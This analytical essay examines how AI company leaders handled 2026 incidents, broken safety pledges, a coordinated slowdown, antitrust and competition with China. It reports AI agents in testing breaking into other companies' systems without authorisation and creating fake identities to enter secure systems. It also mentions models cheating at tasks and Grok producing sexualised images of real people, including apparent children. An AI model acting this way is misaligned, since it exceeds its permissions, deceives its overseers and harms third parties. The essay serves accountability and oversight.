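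Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents took unauthorised actions while the institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that one created fake online identities to get into secure systems. The institute disclosed this itself. It has no product to launch, so commercial pressure can't explain every failure to contain a model.

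Meta confirmed in August 2026 that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported Google's case in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Both companies made their admissions after OpenAI did, and they may have looked for such cases only because OpenAI had found one.

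### Grok's images

SpaceXAI's best documented case involves its chatbot, Grok, which answers users in public on X, Elon Musk's social network. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexual images, and it posted the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

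The images were public on X, so nobody had to disclose them, but the company's leaders were still slow to act. On January 9, 2026, the company limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but let subscribers continue. About five days later, it announced that Grok would stop putting real people into revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He may have been using a narrow definition that excluded images of children in bikinis, but a leader who meant to deal with the harm would not have begun with that statement.

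### Which companies were quickest to tell?

The table compares the cases by when outsiders learned of them and by how much the company volunteered.

| Case | Who brought it to light | When outsiders learned | What the company volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported an unknown intruder | 8 days after the break-in ended, and 1 day after OpenAI made the connection | A long report and access for outside investigators, with little on executives' decisions |
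| OpenAI, Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a search of old runs | Victim told after 84 days, 29 of them after OpenAI had documented the breach | A brief email, then an apology once the prime minister had spoken |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Reuters | Weeks after staff knew, according to employees | A confirmation, without the date it found out |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Anthropic | Between July 30 and September 9 | An assessment that found its own models misaligned |
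| Meta, one company | Meta confirmed it | August | Confirmation that a model had entered a real company's systems |
| Google, three companies | Google confirmed it | September | Confirmation of the break-ins |
| SpaceXAI, Grok images | Users of X | At once | Two rounds of restrictions, about five days apart |

OpenAI looks worst in any table of incidents partly because it has published the most. 杨 reports that it has had the most worrying incidents, and that experts found some of its cases the most troubling. But a company that searches billions of runs will find more misbehaviour than one that searches none. Suppose two companies each had 20 incidents, and one searched and published 19 while the other didn't search and published one. Newspapers would call the first company reckless, and a leader who understood this might decide not to look. Outsiders should therefore give a company credit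 for cases it found and reported itself, and be suspicious of a rival with a short list until they know how hard it searched.

That allowance does not cover OpenAI's delays. The company was fastest to disclose when silence would have gained it least. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when Hugging Face was already investigating and would probably have identified the culprit anyway. It took 29 days to tell Australia, which suspected nothing, and according to its employees, it said nothing about the wiki until a reporter had the story. Three cases are too few to prove a habit, and investigators had a great many runs to review at the time of the Australian case.

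### Did OpenAI come to accept the danger as normal?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed on a very cold morning. Engineers had found seals damaged by hot gas after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable and recorded it through the proper channels, and the shuttle flew again. They came to expect damage that should have grounded it.

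The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers objected, and the engineers' own managers reversed the advice. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) found that the managers had mostly followed the rules, in an organisation whose idea of an acceptable risk had shifted a little with every safe flight. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She disagreed with the many people who had concluded that the managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. She also described "structural secrecy", in which dividing work between departments stops anyone from seeing the whole pattern.

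OpenAI's decision of June 27 fits her account well. Trained staff saw agents communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended, and judged that the test could continue. They had probably grown used to misbehaviour, because models cheat at their tasks so often that OpenAI calls fighting it "a constant effort". Structural secrecy fits even better, since one team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders handling the outage in July had not connected the two sightings.

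The July outage fits less well, because the security team acted on the problem. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' passwords and reported the flaw to the software's maker, as one would after an attack by a human intruder. It then fixed the server and restarted the tests within two days, without finding out why the agents had been attacking it.

The employees' emails hardly fit Vaughan's account of Challenger. If executives read a plain warning about monitoring and put the release date first, they knowingly accepted a risk to keep to a schedule, which is the explanation Vaughan rejected. That explanation also puts more blame on the individuals. NASA's standards slipped over several years, whereas the signs at OpenAI cover about two months, though the company ran a great many tests in that time. A longer record might change the conclusion. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports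 for 12 OpenAI releases before he resigned, wrote that the company hurried from one launch to the next without enough care, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026).

On this evidence, normalisation explains what OpenAI's staff did in June better than it explains what its executives did with the emails. If staff had come to see escapes as routine, OpenAI needs people from outside the team to review what the team has learned to accept, and one person who receives every report. But if executives knowingly put the launch first, better reports won't help much, and someone else needs the power to stop the tests.

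### Which failures belong to the leaders?

Chief executives could not have foreseen some of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI's agents used flaws in other companies' software that the makers had not discovered. No leader could have ordered a repair for those flaws, or for the particular setting that left Anthropic's test environment connected. Leaders are seldom at fault for such errors, but they can be at fault for how their company prepares for them.

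The decision to test models with their safeguards off is harder to classify. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to calling the AI "rogue" because "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He is right that people made the choice, but it was defensible because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to. One expert also told Scientific American that such testing was "totally normal".

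Running those tests without watching them closely was a different choice, and the leaders are to blame for it. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and was surprised to learn that OpenAI had not been doing so. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails it already used in its products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. OpenAI's own employees had complained about the lack of monitoring. Such monitoring takes a good deal of computing power that would otherwise go to research, and only senior people can decide to divert it.

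How much blame leaders deserve also depends on what they knew at the time. Before July, the head of another company could plausibly say that nobody had seen agents work together to attack a real business. After OpenAI's announcement on July 21, every frontier developer knew this could happen, so a chief executive who let unmonitored hacking tests continue into August could not use that defence.

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a company fails to disclose a problem, because there is no technical question to resolve. OpenAI's engineers had found and documented the Medicare breach by August 12. Someone with authority then needed to tell the Australian government, but nobody did so for 29 days.

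## Have leaders kept their safety promises?

Leaders of AI companies have usually kept their promises to publish safety documents, though often late. They have a worse record on promises that required computing power or time. According to insiders, OpenAI never gave its long-term safety team the computing power it had announced, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if safeguards fell behind. The best example of such a promise being at least partly kept is OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026. Anthropic has also held models back at some sacrifice, but no promise required it to.

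| Company and date | What it promised | What happened | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | To spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and insiders said it never received that much | Other research teams would continue the work |
| Google, July 2023 | To publish a report on every significant new public model | The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came three weeks after the model | The first release was experimental |
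| Anthropic, September 2023 | To pause if it could not put safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level | Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 | Tests were ambiguous, governments were slow and rivals might not stop |
| xAI, May 2024 | To publish a safety framework by February 2025 | It published a draft on time and the finished version in August 2025 | It let its own later deadline pass without comment |
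| OpenAI, April 2025 | To halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards | It paused some work on Astra and continued the rest | The paused work did not yet meet its new security rules |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | To write a sabotage report for each clearly stronger model | It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | None needed |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | To outdo outside bug hunters at finding ways around its safeguards by January 2027 | It met the goal in October 2026 | None needed |

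### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made the 2023 pledge when it set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew tenfold, it could have met the pledge with 2% of the new total.

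Even so, about half a dozen people told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never received its share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had just quit in frustration, but he had run the team and knew what it had asked for.

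In August 2024 Sam Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This promise differs from the earlier one because it could cover the filters that stop ChatGPT from producing abuse, which OpenAI would need anyway to keep its customers. Outsiders can't check either promise without figures for how much computing each team used.

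### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI kept reorganising the people responsible for safety. In October 2024 it broke up its AGI readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after concluding that no frontier developer was ready for AGI. In early 2026 it disbanded the mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote its stated aim of benefiting humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president.

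On August 17 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by the next day. Engadget corrected its own version in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

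The break-up is therefore unconfirmed, but in both accounts separate people are responsible for separate dangers. This may leave nobody below Jain with the job of noticing how the dangers combine, for instance when a model that is good at hacking is also good at deceiving its testers. OpenAI's later conduct is somewhat reassuring, because within six weeks of the report its staff had rated Astra as Critical and found enough wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra to stop its release. Safety researchers who work inside other teams may also see a new model earlier, but they are more likely to have a manager with a launch date to meet.

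### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause, still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was based on if-then rules. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company had to have stronger protection against misuse and theft.

Anthropic replaced these rules on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were harmless, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

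Anthropic also doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the American government had moved slowly and become more interested in competition.

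Competition was another reason for the change. One executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and a board member defended the change as a way to avoid locking the company into a course it couldn't alter later. Firstpost reports that co-founder Jared Kaplan said the old policy had fallen behind the technology.

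Anthropic presented the rewrite as coming before its models reached the higher danger levels, but the models may have been close, and the old rules might soon have required expensive measures. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked.

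The new policy requires Anthropic to publish safety goals, grade its own progress and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic has done much of this so far. It published its first report in February and its second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The second report is fairly frank. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers, but that if it existed, Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

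Anthropic also met its goal of finding more ways around its biological weapons safeguards than outside bug hunters could. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that the company tested against bug bounties held between April and September 2026, which paid outsiders for finding flaws. Meeting the goal was a research achievement, since Anthropic had set it with only moderate confidence, but missing it would not have obliged the company to stop anything.

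### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception. If a careless rival was about to reach a danger level, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would add little to the danger. It would then press the American government to regulate.

Since February, rivals' actions have become central to Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the newest version Anthropic (2026) listed on December 2, commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it has made a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument,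 it must delay until it matches their precautions.

Suppose three companies are neck and neck. Anthropic and one competitor are careful, but the other competitor is reckless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful. The public would probably most want a promise to apply in a close race with a reckless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it makes that decision itself and judges whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough.

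OpenAI's exception is narrower in one respect, since it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model and requires OpenAI to stay more careful than that rival. Such exceptions could still lower standards across the industry, because each company could become less careful without breaking its promise, as long as it stayed slightly more careful than a less careful rival.

### What did holding back cost?

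In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and decided not to offer it to the general public. It gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 others that maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

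Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model and gave competitors time to catch up. Outsiders can't easily estimate the cost, because nobody knows how many customers would have paid for such an expensive model. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since participants were to pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6 once they had spent their credits, and it gained publicity and closer ties with some very large customers. The decision was still costly, and most companies with the best product on the market do not withhold it from general sale.

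However, the restriction did not fulfill a promise. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research, but not for hacking as such, and the company did not present the restriction as required by its policy. The same is true of two pauses later that year. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That pause is days old, and how much Anthropic gives up will depend on how long it lasts.

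Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Events in 2026 partly support him. Anthropic paused twice within a year of withdrawing its promise to pause, so its leaders have lately behaved better than their written rules require. But customers and legislators can't rely on this, because the company could become less careful without breaking a promise if Amodei left or sales fell badly.

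OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is different because it had a written rule. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent and tightened security around its weights. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions for longer. It restarted the main run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. OpenAI could presumably use the idle chips for something else, so it lost time on its most important project but not the full value of the computing power.

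Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how strictly one reads it. The company continued smaller-scale work on Astra while it was still strengthening the safeguards. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all work once it judged the model Critical. But it acted in early August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and engineers can hardly test safeguards for a model that nobody may run. OpenAI seems to have kept much of the promise, and made a real sacrifice to do so.

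### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published one about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental, although anyone with a Google account could use the model within days. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking promises it made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

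At the same summit, xAI, now SpaceXAI, promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It produced a draft that month and said it would revise the draft within three months, but the revision took six. Meanwhile, it released its Grok 4 model in July and published the model card about six weeks later.

These delays did no obvious damage, but they reflect badly on the companies because the promises would have been so easy to keep. A developer should already have its test results when it launches a model, and writing them up takes a few people a few days. A late report suggests either that the company was still testing after the launch or that nobody senior cared whether the report was ready. Until the reports came out, customers and independent researchers had to use the models without knowing what the companies had found.

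### How outsiders score the companies

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, tried to measure whether the 16 companies had kept their promises. It used detailed criteria for each commitment to grade the companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

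OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

The researchers measured whether the public could verify each promise, so a zero here doesn't prove that someone could steal the model. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it would score below a company that describes mediocre security in detail. The researchers recommended that companies publish evidence of how they meet their commitments. They graded only the White House commitments, so OpenAI could come first despite what happened to its pledge of computing power.

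The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and an optional company questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Eight outside experts graded eight companies from A to F.

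Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba received a D−. No company scored above D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute has called for a pause in advanced AI development since 2023, so it might have chosen indicators that make companies look unprepared. Using outside graders reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because they worked from evidence the institute had gathered.

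Experts can notice things a checklist misses, such as a long safety plan with no way to stop a project. But they cannot see whether a company's safety team received its computing power, or whether a manager discouraged someone from reporting a problem. Companies that answer the questionnaire also choose what to reveal. The grades are a year old and predate Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, the Mythos Preview restriction and the break-ins of summer 2026, so they are a poor guide to how these companies compare now.

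### When is it fair to change a promise?

Companies wrote their early safety policies before they knew what their models would be able to do, and some of their guesses turned out badly. When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. The policy required stricter safeguards for models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act on their own. A year later Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards. It had also promised to test its models every three months. It missed that deadline once, by three days, concluded that the schedule was making its teams rush, and changed the interval to six months.

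Changing a safety promise is not in itself evidence of bad faith. If companies could never make such changes, they would waste effort on useless rules, and their lawyers would make the next promises too vague to break. A reader can tell a revision based on evidence from a retreat under pressure by asking whether what the company has learned about the danger or the safeguards would justify the change even if it had no competitors and no launch to protect. If not, the company is retreating. It also helps to check whether the old rule was about to stop the company from doing something, and whether any result would stop it under the new rule.

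Anthropic's six-month interval is justified whether or not anyone else is building AI, because rushed tests are worse. A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to judge. The company decided that its security standard did not have to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill. It argued that the danger from biological weapons came mostly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, rather than from a few employees stealing the model. This argument is about the danger, and it may be correct. But Anthropic first activated the standard that same month, so outsiders could reasonably suspect that it had been unable to meet the original version.

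Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause mostly fails the test. Ambiguous results would be a problem even without competitors, but they are a reason for more caution, and Anthropic itself had responded to them by adding safeguards. Its case for giving up the pause depends on its rivals. It says the change was "driven by a collective action problem", in which one careful company stops, careless ones continue and the world ends up less safe, but it also says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore retreated from a promise because of something it expected its competitors to do. That could still be the right decision, and Anthropic deserves credit for explaining it so plainly.

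OpenAI more clearly failed to keep its computing pledge. It never announced that it had found long-term safety research to need less computing power than it had thought. Google's explanation fails too, because calling a model experimental does not change what the public can do with it.

Weakening a safety promise harms people who relied on it, even when the change is justified. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Some of them may have turned down other jobs because of the promise to pause. Under Anthropic's current policy, its board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Giving ninety days' public notice would be a small burden, and it would let staff, customers and legislators object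 while the old promise was still in force.

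## Could one company's leaders slow down alone?

A company's leaders can slow their own work without anyone else's agreement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did so for weeks at a time in 2026. But they can't slow their rivals, so a delay that sets their company back considerably may benefit the public very little. Leaders who call AI dangerous and keep building it usually rely on some version of this argument, which excuses some of their decisions much better than others.

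### Why keep building something dangerous?

Dario Amodei calls his answer the "race to the top". In his November essay, he writes that the odds of disaster from AI depend on how developers train, test and guard their models, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll. He thinks one careful company can therefore improve the odds for the whole industry. Other developers can copy the safety methods it publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee every developer. Its good practices also attract staff, which pushes competitors to adopt them. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

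Amodei denies that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. But he admits that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing leads other companies to race too. He thinks this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, though he thinks the example would be less powerful. If a close second has nearly as much influence as the leader, Anthropic could slow down by a few months and still pursue its strategy.

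When one company makes a safety commitment, its rivals sometimes follow. When Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access to its staff and systems, Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Cynics say leaders exaggerate the danger to sell their products or to get rules that hurt smaller rivals. Alexander (2026) answers them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that leaders' fears are reasonable, but it doesn't explain why people with those fears should build the technology.

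Leaders also say that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Anthropic gave this reason when it withdrew its promise to pause, and gave it again in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create the tools for slowing down together.

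### Nine hours in September

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* how leaders from four rival companies endorsed a slowdown within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, 2026. At 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei published his essay on "pacing", or slowing gains in capability without stopping them. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

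Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could now learn a great deal from the models they had, and he thought an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

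In an interview Fortune released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Altman didn't need a rival's consent for this decision, and it spared OpenAI from having to please public shareholders while it held models back. The decision did not itself slow any model. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale ten weeks later.

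The politics of that week give some reason for suspicion. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that an Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier, saying that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". Congressional elections were 51 days away, and legislators wanted to be seen doing something. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

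### Who has slowed down since?

Anthropic has gone furthest towards meeting Sacks's challenge. It postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh adds that the start moved from November to January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment and security, and more than 100 others were following. Its pause in general releases will last until it has better software for detecting misuse.

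Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety researchers may use it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if an AI nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days, and he calls the offer lame. The delay could be shorter, because his figure assumes that no other work brings the next model closer during each wait.

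The six weeks are a more serious sacrifice. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and if the gap is three months, Anthropic has given up almost half of it. But he calls all these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could drop them. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, but shareholders apparently don't always punish a company for slowing down.

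OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within about two weeks of Altman's endorsement, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Altman said the company didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

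The other companies have given outsiders much less to judge them by. Google DeepMind took part in those talks, but Hassabis did not pair his endorsement with a delay. Neither did Musk, whose agreement that "Dario is right" did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Meta was not among the four companies whose leaders spoke up that day.

### Why two careful companies might still race

A simple example from game theory shows how competition could stop leaders from slowing down even if they would all prefer to. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers measure how well each company does.

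| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If company B paces, company A gets 8 by pacing and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. A therefore gains 2 by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

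Now suppose a company loses 4 whenever it races, perhaps because a regulator fines it or because customers and staff leave. A now gets 6 from racing if B paces and 1 if B races. It still gets 8 or 3 from pacing, which is better by 2 in either case. Both companies therefore pace, and neither incurs the penalty.

In this example, any penalty above 2 would work if inspectors caught every company that raced. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be above 4, because a company that raced would lose only half of it on average. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company partly because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing who has broken it. His race to the top is also an attempt to create a penalty, one that job applicants and customers would impose instead of a government.

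The example leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose each company that races also does an expected harm of 6 to the public. When both race, they gain a total of 10 and the public loses 12. If each company gained 9 instead of 5 when both raced, they would have no reason to regret it, but the public would still lose 12. Companies may therefore agree on a pace that suits them but is too fast for other people.

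There are also more than two companies. If A and B agree to slow down and C does not, C gets the advantage that A and B each feared giving the other. Any penalty would have to apply to every serious competitor, including those in China.

Finally, companies often can't tell who is racing. They face the same choice again with each new model, so A could promise to pace for as long as B does. If A broke that promise, it would gain 2 once and then lose 3 in every later round, because B would start racing too. That threat deters A only if B can see what A is doing, and companies train their models in private. It also fails if leaders believe the next model will settle the contest for good, because then there are no later rounds. Leaders who expect AI to start improving itself very soon may believe something close to that.

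### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

American competition law restricts agreements between companies, so it doesn't stop Anthropic from delaying its own model. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers promised each other not to train a better model before March, a court might well treat the promise as an agreement to stop competing.

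Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging such an agreement. They asked for an injunction and triple damages. Stan reports that they relied on public statements and press reports and had no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The consumers treat the essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a waiver from competition law, which they cite as proof that the companies knew the risk. They cite Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

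To address this problem, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause and tell other developers, who should also pause similar work until adequate precautions are in place. They described four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law. They named competition law as a major obstacle and suggested that having an outside body pass on the warnings might avoid some of the difficulty.

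The companies could ask Congress for an antitrust exemption, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a ruse. Most of the competition experts who answered a poll for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, and one noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that stifle competition. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work, and lost. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, which is a much smaller step than agreeing to delay a model.

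Many of the experts wanted the government to give guidance. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. The department responds with a business review letter. Leaders who say that competition law prevents them from acting should be able to show that they have asked the department.

### What about China?

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much time as their companies are ahead of China's. If they slow by more, he argues, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. According to Parekh, Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

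Competition with China is a weaker excuse for one company than for all of them. If Anthropic waits six weeks while OpenAI and Google carry on, America's lead over China hardly changes, and Anthropic mainly falls behind its American rivals. A chief executive who says his company can't slow down because of China needs to explain why those rivals wouldn't keep America ahead without it.

China matters more if making AI safe takes years. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead allows, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would have America pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show that it is serious. It would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely could. Amodei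 rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

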